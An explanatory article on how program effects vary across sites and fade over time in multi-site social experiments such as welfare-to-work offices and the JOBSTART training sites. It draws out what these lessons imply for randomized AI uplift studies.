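# Site effects and fade-out in multi-site social experiments, and what they imply for AI uplift studies

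## What multi-site experiments and AI uplift studies measure

A social experiment is a large randomized trial of a public program such as job training, preschool or cash support for poor families. By many accounts the first was the New Jersey Income Maintenance Experiment, which the U.S. Office of Economic Opportunity began in 1968 to learn how income transfers and tax rates affect how much people work. *Social Experiments in the Labor Market* (Rothstein and von Wachter, 2016) covers that experiment and later trials of job-search help, subsidized jobs and programs that push welfare recipients into work. Many social experiments were multi-site, meaning that researchers ran them in several places at once and randomly assigned people to a program or a control group separately within each site. A site is the place where people use the program, such as a welfare office, a school or a firm. Raudenbush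 and Bloom (2015), in *Learning About and From Variation in Program Impacts Using Multisite Trials*, compare a multi-site experiment to a "fleet" of experiments.

AI uplift studies apply the method to software. Researchers give some people access to an AI system, usually a large language model (LLM, the kind of program behind ChatGPT), withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups perform.

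Multi-site experiments and AI uplift studies both estimate an effect for the people who took part, but the person who has to act on the estimate usually works somewhere else. It is not obvious what effect a school principal in another state or a firm in another industry should expect, even from a similar program or tool. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tutors by one researcher. One hinted that a little AI-powered math practice might help struggling middle schoolers. In the other, an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and hurt their grades. Both the tool and the students differed, so comparing the two studies cannot show which difference mattered. A multi-site experiment is more informative on this point because the program is at least nominally the same while the place varies.

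### Random assignment and the effect of an offer

Weiss, Bloom and Brock (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework for Studying the Sources of Variation in Program Effects*, define the effect of a program offer on one person as the difference between the outcome she would have with the offer and the outcome she would have without it. Nobody can observe both. Researchers can compare a group that got the offer with a group that did not, but if people choose for themselves, those who join may be more motivated than the rest, or worse off. Statistical adjustment works only if the researcher has thought of every trait that matters and measured it well, which Raudenbush and Bloom call "a tall order." With random assignment, the two groups differ at the outset only by chance, so the later difference between their average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

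Researchers call this difference the intention-to-treat effect. It compares people who got an offer with people who did not, whether or not they used it. Suppose an office offers training to 1,000 people. The 600 who attend each earn $500 more a year as a result, and the other 400 gain nothing. The intention-to-treat effect is $300 a year, averaged over all 1,000. Dropping the 400 would bring back the selection that randomization removed, because people who attend differ from people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of AI help for 153 laboratory novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their main analysis included the 25 who quit early or missed too many sessions, and counted them as not having completed the work. They also analyzed the 128 who stayed, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the people who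 persevere with an AI may differ from those who persevere without one.

Outcomes come in dollars, course credits or test points, which are hard to compare. Researchers therefore often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, a measure of how widely individuals differ. A gain of 0.20 SD would move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 58th percentile. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, report a trial with 2,379 undergraduates in which access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a student from the middle to about the 36th percentile.

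However, an effect size in SD units depends on which group's standard deviation is used. *How Much Do the Effects of Education and Training Programs Vary* (Weiss, Bloom and colleagues, 2016) explains that it can come from a national or state population or from the study's own control group. A 10-point gain is 0.10 SD if the standard deviation is 100, but 0.20 SD in a remedial class where scores are closer together and the standard deviation is 50.

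Randomization gives an unbiased estimate of a treatment's effect on the people in the trial, at that place and time, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate holds for anyone else. Rothstein and von Wachter give the example of a bonus for unemployed people who find work, which may have a very different effect in a town with full employment than in one in recession. Enrolling more people in the first town would make the estimate for that town more precise, but it wouldn't show how the bonus works in the second.

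### The average across sites and the spread around it

To describe a program that runs in many places, Weiss and colleagues write B_j for the true intention-to-treat effect at site j, the effect a researcher would find there with unlimited participants. For J sites, the average effect across sites is

β = (B₁ + B₂ + … + B_J) / J

Each site counts once, however many people it serves. The site effect is the gap between one site and this average, B_j − β. The cross-site standard deviation, τ (tau), is the typical size of that gap:

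τ = √{[(B₁ − β)² + (B₂ − β)² + … + (B_J − β)²] / J}

The definitions of β and τ let the number of sites grow without limit, so both parameters describe a population of sites, and any real trial can only estimate them.

Suppose two programs both have an average effect (β) of 0.20 SD, and each program's effects follow a bell curve across sites. In the first, the standard deviation of effects across sites (τ) is 0.10 SD, so about two-thirds of sites have effects between 0.10 and 0.30 SD, and roughly one in forty has a negative effect. In the second, τ is 0.20 SD, and about one site in six has a negative effect. A policymaker who reads only the average would consider the two programs equally safe.

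Estimates from single sites scatter more widely than the true effects. With 100 people at a site, half of them in the program group, chance alone gives the estimated effect a standard error of about 0.20 SD. Forty offices with identical true effects would therefore still appear to differ widely when ranked from best to worst. To estimate τ, researchers subtract the chance variance from the observed variance. If the site estimates have a standard deviation of 0.25 SD, then τ is √(0.25² − 0.20²), or 0.15 SD. Weiss and colleagues do the equivalent with a statistical model, and across 15 trials they found variation ranging from undetectable to large.

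A trial at one site estimates that site's true effect, B_j, but cannot estimate τ, the standard deviation of true effects across sites. The true effects at two sites drawn from the same population typically differ by about 1.4 times τ (√2 × τ), and making the first trial larger does not reduce this difference. The same limits apply to a trial of an AI tool in one firm or laboratory.

### Why the same program works differently in different places

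Weiss, Bloom and Brock trace variation in a program's effects to the people it serves, the context in which it runs, and the treatment contrast, which is the difference between what the treatment and control groups received. The contrast causes the effect, and the people and context make it larger or smaller.

Theory gives little guidance about which clients a program will help most. The most disadvantaged have the most room to improve, but the least disadvantaged may be better able to use the help, and people in the middle may have some of both advantages. Theory is also little help in predicting how local conditions will change a program's effect. A job program may achieve nothing at 20 percent unemployment because there are too few openings, and little at 5 percent because its clients would have found work on their own.

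Weiss, Bloom and Brock illustrate the treatment contrast with two hypothetical high schools that both add the same mandatory counseling session. In the first school, program students attend 2.6 sessions on average and other students attend 1.5, a contrast of 1.1 sessions, and graduation rises by one percentage point. In the second, teachers press program students to attend, and they average 5.5 sessions while other students average 1.3. The contrast is 4.2 sessions, and graduation rises by 11 percentage points.

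BRIGHT in Burkina Faso and IMAGINE in neighboring Niger both built good schools in villages. BRIGHT raised math and French scores by about 0.4 SD, while IMAGINE had negligible effects. Only 60 percent of the comparison villages in Burkina Faso already had a school, compared with 99 percent in Niger, so BRIGHT raised enrollment by 20 percentage points and IMAGINE by 4. Other things differed between the two countries, which means this is not proof, but access to existing schools is a more convincing explanation than anything about the new buildings. Staff can therefore deliver a program exactly as planned and still achieve nothing if people nearby can get the same help elsewhere.

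### Fade-out, persistence and transfer

Site effects are differences between places. Fade-out is the shrinking of a measured effect on the same outcome after the program ends, and persistence is the part of the effect that remains. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a program whose effect on math scores is 0.30 SD when it ends and 0.10 SD a year later. A third of the effect has persisted and two-thirds has faded.

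An effect is a gap between two groups, so it can fade because the control group catches up, even if the treated group forgets nothing. Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects*, think this is probably the usual pattern after early childhood programs that teach academic skills. In this pattern, the treated children keep improving after the program, but the control children improve faster.

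Fade-out is different from failure to transfer. If arithmetic tutoring never improves reading, there is no effect on reading to fade. Bailey and colleagues use "emergence" for cases in which gains in academic or social skills shrink and benefits later appear in a different domain, such as high school graduation or adult earnings. A program can therefore be worth the money even if most of its effect on test scores fades.

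### Uplift studies and the people who use them

An uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes human performance compared with a stated alternative, usually through a randomized trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) concede in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the name is a misnomer, since AI access does not always improve performance. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute has reserved the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm, while OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, without human participants.

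The usual design in biology gives everyone the internet and gives one group an AI system as well. Hong and colleagues did this in a physical laboratory and blocked LLMs on the control group's computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for tasks that people can do on a computer. Uplift in these studies means what AI adds to a search engine, so the figure depends on the control group as much as on the model. One of the 16 researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made this point about trials of the AI coding assistant Copilot, noting that programmers already had autocomplete. As AI spreads into everyday tools, the internet without AI is the real alternative for fewer and fewer people.

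Paskov and colleagues report that AI developers and governments increasingly use uplift studies when deciding how to deploy or regulate the most capable models. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of such models, and laws in New York and California require companies to report safety evaluations publicly. These laws concern evaluation in general, and uplift studies are one form of it. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, six dealt mainly with biology and seven tried in some way to assess worst-case misuse. Other studies in the wider literature measure productivity in software, legal work and customer service.

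Those 16 studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. By the standard rule of thumb, a two-group trial with 110 participants can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, unless the researchers can predict much of the outcome from data collected beforehand. Half a standard deviation is a large effect by the standards of education research, so a null result from a trial of this size does not rule out important effects.

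### Internal, external and construct validity

Internal validity is the degree to which a study supports the claim that AI access, and nothing else, caused the difference between its groups. It is lower if people in the no-AI group secretly use a chatbot on their phones.

External validity is the degree to which an effect holds for other people, places, times and outcomes. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about using law students to study AI in legal work, because practicing lawyers cost too much. The effect may be different for a partner with twenty years of experience.

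Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept researchers want to study. If graders reward fluency, an AI that makes essays more fluent raises scores even if the writers' reasoning has not improved.

More trials do not automatically bring more external validity. The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers with causal evidence on AI in education, up from 20 in the March review, but still warns against generalizing the findings broadly across American schools. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in those schools.

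### How far the two kinds of trial are alike

A welfare office that runs job-search classes and a firm that hands out chatbot licenses both offer help that people may not take up, and those people have other ways of managing. The effect depends on who they are, where they work and what they would have done otherwise, so concepts from social experiments apply to AI trials with little adjustment.

A social program varies with the staff who deliver it, such as the caseworkers in a welfare office, but two firms can run an identical AI model. Using the same model removes one source of site effects, though perhaps not the largest. Users still differ in how well they prompt a model and judge its answers, and control groups still differ in the tools they have.

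Change over time is the harder problem. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests while his team was preparing a study, after an update that left its name unchanged. Users also get better with practice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed conversations from the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025, and found that the models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Model change differs from fade-out, in which a program stays the same but its effect on past participants shrinks. The trial's estimate may be sound for the 2025 models, but later users will be working with different ones.

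## Welfare-to-work programs in 59 local offices

Under the Family Support Act of 1988, the U.S. government funded state programs to move parents from welfare into work. States designed their own versions, and local offices ran them differently. MDRC, a nonprofit research organization, evaluated three sets of these programs with randomized experiments. The evaluations used the same measure of earnings and were otherwise similar enough for researchers to pool their data later. The pooled data show how much the effect of one kind of program can vary from office to office.

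### The three experiments

California's welfare-to-work program was called Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN). MDRC's *GAIN* covers 33,000 recipients of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash welfare program, in six counties. They entered GAIN between early 1988 and mid-1990. The program put unusual emphasis on basic education for people who had trouble with reading, math or English.

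Florida's Project Independence relied more on cheap job-search help and gave people less access to classes. Partway through the study, funding cuts, a hiring freeze and a fast-growing caseload left the staff with less to offer. The pooled data include only people who entered in 1991, after the cuts began, because researchers surveyed the staff only during that period.

The third experiment was the National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies (NEWWS), which tested eleven programs in seven cities and counties across six states. People entered it between 1991 and 1994.

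All three programs were mandatory for many welfare recipients, and staff could cut the grant of anyone who stayed away without a good reason. Control group members did not have to take part and got no services from the programs, but they could still look for classes or training themselves.

In *Modeling the Performance of Welfare-to-Work Programs* (2001), Bloom, Hill and Riccio pooled data on 69,399 single mothers in 59 local offices from the three experiments: 22 offices in GAIN, 10 in Florida and 27 in NEWWS. They published the analysis in 2003 as *Linking program implementation and effectiveness*. The offices had between 177 and 4,418 people in the study, with an average of 1,176. They are not a random sample of welfare offices. For example, the researchers had to drop 15 Florida offices where nobody had asked clients which services they received.

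The treatment contrast was modest. Averaged across offices, 22 percent of the program group got job-search help, against 5 percent of the control group. The figures were 19 and 8 percent for basic education, and 27 and 22 percent for vocational training. Vocational training was the most common service in the program group, but the programs increased its use the least because so many people in the control group found it on their own.

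### Riverside and the other California counties

Riverside County, east of Los Angeles, had by far the largest effects in GAIN. Its program group earned an average of $3,113 more than its control group over three years, a gain of 49 percent, according to the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Welfare Reform Notes*. Welfare payments fell by $1,983 per participant. Riverside also had the lowest net cost of the six counties, at $1,597 per participant against an average of $3,422. The institute lists Alameda, Butte and San Diego, but not Los Angeles or Tulare, as also having both higher earnings and welfare savings, though the effects in those three counties were smaller than in Riverside.

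The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the researchers called Riverside's results "the most impressive results ever found" for a large program of this kind. Several practices set the county apart. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Social Programs That Work Review* (2017) notes that staff urged everyone to take a job, even a low-paid one, and that the county judged its staff partly on how many clients they placed. Staff also pressed people in basic education to look for work at the same time, and about 30 percent of them took part in job search. About a third of participants faced enforcement for noncompliance in their first year, and 6 percent eventually lost some benefits.

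Any of these could explain Riverside's success, and so could something about the county that nobody recorded. Random assignment within Riverside shows that the program as a whole raised earnings there, but not which part of the program did it or whether the same program would have worked in Tulare.

Los Angeles County tried a version of Riverside's approach. According to the Economic Roundtable, a research group, the county adopted "work first" in 1993 because of the Riverside evaluation. In *The Los Angeles Jobs-First GAIN Evaluation*, MDRC studied the strongly employment-focused program that the county ran from January 1995 to March 1998. MDRC found that this program raised employment and earnings by more than the county's earlier, education-focused one had. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy a successful site, but the two Los Angeles programs ran in different years and nobody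 randomly assigned people between them, so changes in the local job market could explain part of the improvement.

The Economic Roundtable also objected that a program could count as a success because it cut welfare payments, even if families remained far from supporting themselves. This objection is a little unfair to evaluations that also measured earnings, but the Los Angeles results partly support it. Recipients there earned more but received less welfare, so their total income stayed about the same.

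### How much the 59 offices differed

In the pooled data, the estimated effect on earnings over the first two years ranged across offices from a loss of $1,412 to a gain of $4,217. The average was a gain of $883 in 1996 dollars, or 18 percent of what the control group earned. Thirteen estimates were negative, but none of these was statistically significant.

Part of this range is noise. In *Using Multisite Experiments to Study Cross-Site Variation in Treatment Effects*, Bloom, Raudenbush and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed the same 59 offices to separate true differences from chance. They estimated an average effect of $878 and a standard deviation of true effects across offices (τ) of $771, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $527 to $1,049. The raw office estimates had a standard deviation of $1,209, which would overstate the true spread by more than half.

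To judge a single office, the researchers combine its own estimate with the average of all offices:

best estimate for office j = λ_j × (its own estimate) + (1 − λ_j) × (average of all offices)

The weight λ_j depends on how noisy the office's own estimate is:

λ_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

Here V_j is the variance that chance alone would produce in office j's estimate. Two-year earnings had a standard deviation of about $10,000 in the program group and $9,000 in the control group. If six in ten people are in the program group, an office with 1,176 people has a standard error of about $560, and its own estimate gets a weight of 65 percent. At the smallest office, with 177 people, the standard error is about $1,440 and the weight falls to 22 percent. If both offices reported a gain of $4,000, the best estimate would be about $2,920 for the larger office and $1,570 for the smaller.

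This calculation is right for a single office, but it pulls the estimates for the whole group too close together. The researchers therefore widened the 59 results until their spread matched τ. About 6 offices then had negative effects, compared with 15 in the raw estimates. A state official looking for failing offices in the raw list would have found more than twice as many as there probably were.

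So the differences between offices were smaller than they first appeared but still large. A τ of $771 is almost as big as the average effect, and the whole confidence interval lies well above zero.

### Office practices and local unemployment

Bloom, Hill and Riccio wanted to know what the more effective offices did differently. They used a survey of 1,225 caseworkers to score each office on, for example, how strongly staff pushed clients to take a job quickly and how hard they tried to learn about each client's circumstances. They then modeled each office's effect as a function of its management, its services and the local unemployment rate, adjusting for differences in clients. The table gives the main results. Each row shows the predicted change in the average two-year earnings effect, which was $879 in this model, when one characteristic rises by one standard deviation across offices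 and the others stay the same.

| Office characteristic | Size of the increase | Change in the earnings effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on quick job entry | 1 SD on the survey scale | +$720 |
| Personal attention to clients | 1 SD on the survey scale | +$428 |
| Caseload | 67 more clients per caseworker | −$268 |
| Treatment contrast in basic education | 13 percentage points | −$205 |
| Local unemployment | 3.1 percentage points | −$291 |

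The link with quick job entry is the strongest. It was still $525 after the researchers removed the offices in Riverside's GAIN program and in Portland, Oregon, the most successful place in NEWWS, so it does not depend only on a few very successful offices. The result for personal attention is less robust. It fell to $204 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out 17 offices that had randomized people earlier, as they applied for benefits or had their eligibility reviewed.

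In these data, job programs did more good when unemployment was low than when it was high. Either result would have been consistent with theory. Unemployment varied widely, from 3.5 to 14.3 percent, with an average of 7.4 percent.

Differences in clients explained only 16 percent of the variation in effects between offices. The gain was $653 larger for women with a high school diploma or an equivalent certificate, which suggests that the programs worked better for more employable women. But it was also $444 larger for women who had been on welfare for the whole previous year, which suggests the opposite. Adding office characteristics raised the share of variation explained to 80 percent, but that figure is probably too high because the model uses ten office characteristics to explain only 59 offices.

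None of these links has the backing of random assignment. Researchers randomized people within each office, which makes each office's effect trustworthy apart from chance, but nobody randomized offices to push quick jobs or to keep caseloads small. An office with a forceful manager might push quick jobs and also hire better staff, and the model would then credit the first with some of the benefit of the second. The adjustment covers only what the researchers measured. (Others have since reweighted the 59 offices to a common mix of clients, which has the same limitation.)

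Riverside ran a randomized test of one practice, caseload size. It assigned some clients to caseworkers with about 97 clients each and others to caseworkers with about 53, and earnings did not differ. Bloom, Hill and Riccio respond that this seems to contradict the table because the harm may begin only when caseloads get very large; the average caseload in their 59 offices was 136 and the highest was 367. A simpler explanation is that the test was too small to detect the effect their model implies, which is a loss of $4 for each extra client, or about $176 for a difference of 44 clients. Because earnings vary so much, a trial would need roughly 100,000 people to detect that difference reliably, more than the pooled data contain. The Riverside result is therefore weak evidence for or against the model.

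### Job-first and education-first programs over time

A two-year follow-up favors programs that put people to work right away, because someone who spends nine months in class earns less during those months and any benefit comes later. The length of the follow-up could therefore partly explain the finding that quick job entry goes with larger effects.

NEWWS tested this directly by randomly assigning people in Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Riverside to a job-first program, an education-first program or a control group. Because the programs were compared within each place, differences between counties can't distort the results. *How Effective Are Different Welfare-to-Work Approaches?* reports on five years of follow-up. The education-first programs brought no added economic benefit, according to Child Trends' *Effectivness of Welfare to Work* (2011). The job-first programs got people into work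 sooner and cost much less, and families ended up about equally well off under either approach. The same was true of people who had entered without a high school diploma or equivalent, who might seem to have the most to gain from schooling.

In *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, Hotz, Imbens and Klerman compared job-first Riverside with counties that had put more weight on training. They combined the experimental results with statistical adjustments because the counties served very different people. Riverside's approach did better in the early years, but the advantage "disappears in later years." Their 2006 version reaches the stronger conclusion that training is relatively more effective in the longer term.

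This change in the gap between two kinds of program is not quite the same as fade-out, because Riverside's own effect may have shrunk, the effects elsewhere may have grown as training began to help, or both. Either way, a state that ranked the counties after three years and copied the top one would have chosen differently if it had waited longer.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully. NEWWS is stronger evidence on job-first against education-first, because it needs no assumption about how to make one county's clients comparable to another's. But it covers only three places, and "education" did not mean the same thing everywhere. Bloom, Hill and Riccio found that more basic education was associated with smaller short-run effects, but more vocational training was not. They suggest that vocational courses are more closely connected to actual jobs, and that many clients were in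 basic education only because staff had pushed them into it. The best programs were not purely job-first either, since both Riverside and Portland offered some basic education. There is fairly good evidence that sending most welfare recipients to basic education first was a poor use of money, but much weaker evidence on whether well-chosen training beats a quick job over a decade.

### How τ compares across education and training trials

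Weiss and colleagues extended their comparison from 15 trials to 16 in the version published in 2017. Bloom, Raudenbush and colleagues report that τ across the 16 is often between 0.10 and 0.25 SD. At 0.09 SD, the welfare offices look fairly uniform by comparison, but their average effect on earnings was itself only 0.10 SD. For someone deciding whether to adopt a program, τ matters mainly relative to the average effect.

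Career Academies combined a high school's ordinary courses with career-related ones and work experience at local employers. In nine schools, the offer of a place raised later earnings by an average of $1,883 a year in the first four years after students were due to graduate, and by $2,313 a year in the next four. The effect showed no sign of fading, although the second estimate is much less precise. Oddly, the offer had almost no effect on graduation or college enrollment, so evaluators who stopped at graduation would have judged the program a failure.

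The estimate of τ for these earnings gains is zero, which Weiss and colleagues interpret as consistently large benefits across schools. They may be right, but the estimate is based on only nine schools with about 160 students each. Each school's estimate for the first four years would have a standard error of roughly $1,900, about as large as the average effect, so true differences of several hundred dollars between schools could easily go undetected.

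The trial of charter middle schools showed the opposite pattern. These are public schools that are exempt from many state and district rules, and 29 of them admitted students by lottery. After a year, the offer of a place had changed reading scores by an average of −0.02 SD, which is close to zero, but τ was 0.15 SD. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one school in five raised reading scores by more than 0.10 SD, and about three in ten lowered them by more than that, so the average is a poor description of most of the schools. In math, the schools' effects moved further apart over time, with τ growing from 0.14 SD after one year to 0.30 SD after two.

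Among the 84 small high schools in New York City with graduation data, an offer of a place raised the four-year graduation rate by an average of 6.7 percentage points, from a base of about 61 percent. The standard deviation of the effect across schools was 11.5 points, so zero is 6.7 / 11.5 = 0.58 standard deviations below the average. If the effects were normally distributed, about 28 percent of the schools, or roughly 24 of the 84, would have a negative effect.

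A negative effect here means only that students would have been more likely to graduate from the other schools open to them. The 28 percent also depends on τ, which is uncertain. If τ were 8 points, the share would be 20 percent, and if it were 15 points, 33 percent. Across that range, a substantial minority of students would have done better without the offer, even though most school districts would welcome the program's average effect. Job Corps, a residential training program for young people, also raised later earnings on average, but its effects varied widely.

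Weiss and colleagues offer some hypotheses, developed partly after they saw the results, about why τ is large for certain programs. One is that effects vary more when a program is loosely defined. Charter schools shared no curriculum or teaching method, whereas an after-school reading program with scripted daily lessons had a τ of only 0.04 SD. Another is that effects vary more when a program replaces most of what people would otherwise experience. A small high school replaces the entire school day. An after-school math program added 48 hours of instruction a year to the 173 that students were already getting, and its estimated τ was zero. By the same reasoning, the effects of an AI tool may vary more between sites if people use it for nearly all their work.

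A program's measured effect at a site also depends on who delivers it. In Tennessee's STAR experiment, researchers randomly assigned both students and teachers to small or regular classes, and many schools had several classes of each kind, so the effect of smaller classes could be separated from the effect of individual teachers. Separating them reduced τ from 0.26 to 0.16 SD in math and from 0.23 to 0.09 SD in reading. Around half of the apparent variation between schools in the benefit of small classes was therefore variation between teachers. The same could be true of the smaller welfare offices. The number of caseworkers who answered the staff survey ranged from 83 at one office to one at another, where a single unusually good or bad caseworker could have accounted for much of the program's measured effect.

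## Job training: the San Jose center, its copies and Job Corps

When one site in a multi-site experiment does far better than the others, policymakers want to copy it. In the 1990s the U.S. Department of Labor tried to copy a job-training center in San Jose, California, and paid for a second randomized experiment to test whether the copies worked.

### San Jose in the JOBSTART experiment

JOBSTART offered basic education, occupational training, support services and help finding a job to poor high school dropouts aged 17 to 21 who read below the eighth-grade level. It ran at 13 sites between 1985 and 1988. Cave, Bos and colleagues (*JOBSTART*, 1993) followed 1,941 people for four years. The program group earned an average of $17,010 over that time and the control group $16,796, a difference of about 1 percent that was not statistically significant.

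The Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose was the exception. In the third and fourth years, its program group earned $6,547 (53 percent) more than its control group, after the researchers adjusted for differences in the sites' clients. The next-largest gain was $2,093, in Atlanta, and four sites had losses. In an earlier experiment with single mothers, CET was the only one of four sites to raise earnings measurably, and five years after entry its program group was still earning almost $100 a month more than its control group (Miller, Bos and colleagues, 2005, *The Challenge of Repeating Success in a Changing World*).

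It was hard to tell what CET was doing right. Trainees attended full time in a setting that resembled a workplace, local employers helped design the courses, and staff turned few applicants away. But CET gave its JOBSTART trainees fewer hours of instruction than the average site (335 against 398) and spent less on them than almost any other site. The most similar program was Chicago Commons, which also taught basic skills as part of job training. Chicago and San Jose had the largest gains of any sites in the second year. San Jose's gains continued, while Chicago's turned into a loss of $1,417 over the third and fourth years. Cave and colleagues suggest that Chicago had trained people for a few occupations that were in demand only for a while, but they had no data to test this.

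### The twelve copies

In 1992 the Labor Department began funding CET to teach its methods to other organizations, which received advice but no money to run the program. Six of the first ten that the department invited into the new experiment agreed to join. In 1997 the department added six centers that CET already ran in California and Nevada, chosen at random from 17. Half of the "copies" were therefore established CET centers, some up to twenty years old.

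Between 1995 and 1999 the 12 sites recruited 1,485 young people who were out of school, and researchers randomly assigned half of these recruits to CET. They also rated how faithfully each site followed the San Jose model: training that resembled work, full-time attendance, close involvement of employers, and a stable organization. Only four sites rated high on all of these, and all four were older CET centers in California. Four of the 12 sites closed before the study ended.

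The table compares the effects at the four most faithful sites with those at the other eight.

| Effect of access to CET | Four most faithful sites | Other eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of training, first year | +218 | +55 |
| Hours of training, all 54 months | +145 | about 0 |
| Earnings, year 3 | −$1,707 | −$293 |
| Earnings, year 4 | +$151 | −$684 |
| Earnings, year 5 (annualized) | +$1,332 | −$719 |

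None of the earnings effects is statistically significant. At the faithful sites, women in the program group were doing better than women in the control group after 30 months, and men were doing worse, but both differences later disappeared. The women's advantage faded because employment kept rising in the control group but fell in the program group.

Only 332 people at the faithful sites answered the final survey, so the estimates for those sites are imprecise. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) reports a standard error of $2,607 for the combined effect for years 3 and 4. That gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about $6,700 to a gain of about $3,600. The faithful copies almost certainly did not match San Jose's original gain of $6,547, but the researchers could have missed a gain half that size.

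### Weak implementation and the organization in charge

Weak implementation probably explains the results at the eight less faithful sites. Some had no close ties to employers and could not find suitable jobs for their graduates. Many students attended irregularly or dropped out. By the end of the study, the program group at these sites had received no more training than the control group, so there was little reason to expect higher earnings.

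This explanation doesn't work for the four faithful sites, unless San Jose had something the ratings missed. Youth Today (2007) quotes the view that CET was hard to replicate "because it was grown organically." This may well be right, since the center had unusually committed staff and had done two decades of local political work. But anyone can say the same of any copy that fails, and the experiment could not test it.

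*Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that tested whether it matters who runs a program. The program gave primary schools an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. The researchers randomly assigned some schools to get the teacher through World Vision, an international charity, and others through the Kenyan government, while a control group got none. Test scores rose by about 0.18 SD in the charity's schools, but the effect in the government's schools was indistinguishable from zero.

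The two sets of teachers had the same contract terms, and measurable differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The researchers think the main causes were bureaucratic and political opposition to the government's version, which delayed it and led teachers to interpret the same contract differently. Because they randomly assigned which organization was in charge, differences between the schools cannot explain the result. A government that forecast its own results from the charity's 0.18 SD effect would have been badly wrong, even in similar schools.

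### Local jobs and a changed control group

San Jose had a booming economy and a high-tech industry, while the four faithful copies were in mostly rural parts of California. Among a subset of trainees who finished their courses at those sites, only 32 percent found jobs that matched their training. Andrews and colleagues also suspect that CET benefited from its connections with San Jose employers, which are much harder to copy than a curriculum.

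The control group had also changed. JOBSTART took only dropouts with poor reading skills, but the later experiment accepted any disadvantaged young person who was out of school, including high school graduates. In the third year, 84 percent of the later control group worked at some point, compared with 62 percent of JOBSTART's. Seventy percent of the later group got some training or education, compared with 56 percent in JOBSTART. Some of that training probably resembled CET's, because other programs had adopted similar practices, partly because of CET's success. CET may therefore have been as good as before but added less to what people could get elsewhere.

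Miller and colleagues tried to check whether CET still helped the kind of people who had been in JOBSTART. They found no effect among high school dropouts, which counts against the idea that the copies failed because their clients were too employable. But the sample was small and they had no reliable reading scores, so they could not identify the people who would have had the most trouble finding other training.

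The state of the economy is a less convincing explanation. Miller and colleagues suggest that the strong economy of the late 1990s made it hard for CET to improve on what young people could achieve alone. But the JOBSTART researchers had listed a strong local labor market as one possible reason for San Jose's success, and the welfare-to-work programs in the 59 offices had larger effects where unemployment was low. Since a strong economy has been offered as a reason for both success and failure, it is little help in predicting the next result.

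The new experiment left out San Jose, which would have been the most informative site to test again. If the original center had also stopped raising earnings by the late 1990s, the copies probably failed to raise them because the economy, the clients or the alternatives had changed, whereas a continued effect in San Jose would have made something about the place or the organization the more likely cause.

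### Choosing the best of thirteen noisy estimates

The Labor Department chose San Jose partly because it had the highest estimate among 13 sites. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, a problem economists call the winner's curse. San Jose's estimate had a standard error of about $1,490, judging from the statistical tests reported by Andrews and colleagues, who had to infer the standard errors because the original data are no longer accessible. If all 13 sites had the same true effect and this standard error, luck alone would put the highest estimate about $2,500 above the average.

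San Jose beat the average by about $5,800, so luck is unlikely to explain its whole lead. To estimate how much of the lead was real, an analyst can use the formula that combined each welfare office's result with the average of all offices. The 13 JOBSTART estimates for years 3 and 4 have an average of $776 and a standard deviation of $2,058. Assuming for simplicity that every site had San Jose's standard error, the calculation is

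τ = √(2,058² − 1,490²) ≈ $1,420

λ = 1,420² / (1,420² + 1,490²) ≈ 0.48

best estimate = 0.48 × $6,547 + 0.52 × $776 ≈ $3,500

The result is a little over half of the original estimate. Several of the other sites were smaller than San Jose, so their estimates were noisier, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to about $2,900. The earlier experiment, which studied a different group, single mothers, suggests an effect of similar size, since a gain of $100 a month comes to $2,400 over two years.

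The formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve across sites, which may not have been the case in JOBSTART. The estimates for the 12 sites other than San Jose have a standard deviation of only about $1,160, less than chance alone would normally produce, so almost all the evidence that the sites truly differed comes from San Jose. Cave and colleagues found no statistically significant variation across the 13 sites, but a test of all the sites together can easily miss one exceptional site among 12 similar ones. If San Jose was exceptional, the formula lowers its estimate too much.

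Andrews and colleagues developed a correction for the winner's curse that does not assume the sites' true effects follow a bell curve. In their simulations of experiments modeled on JOBSTART, the usual estimate for the winning site was too high about 85 percent of the time, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval contained the true effect only about 80 percent of the time. But the correction hardly changed San Jose's estimate in the actual JOBSTART results. San Jose was about three standard errors ahead of Atlanta, so it would probably have come first even with much less luck.

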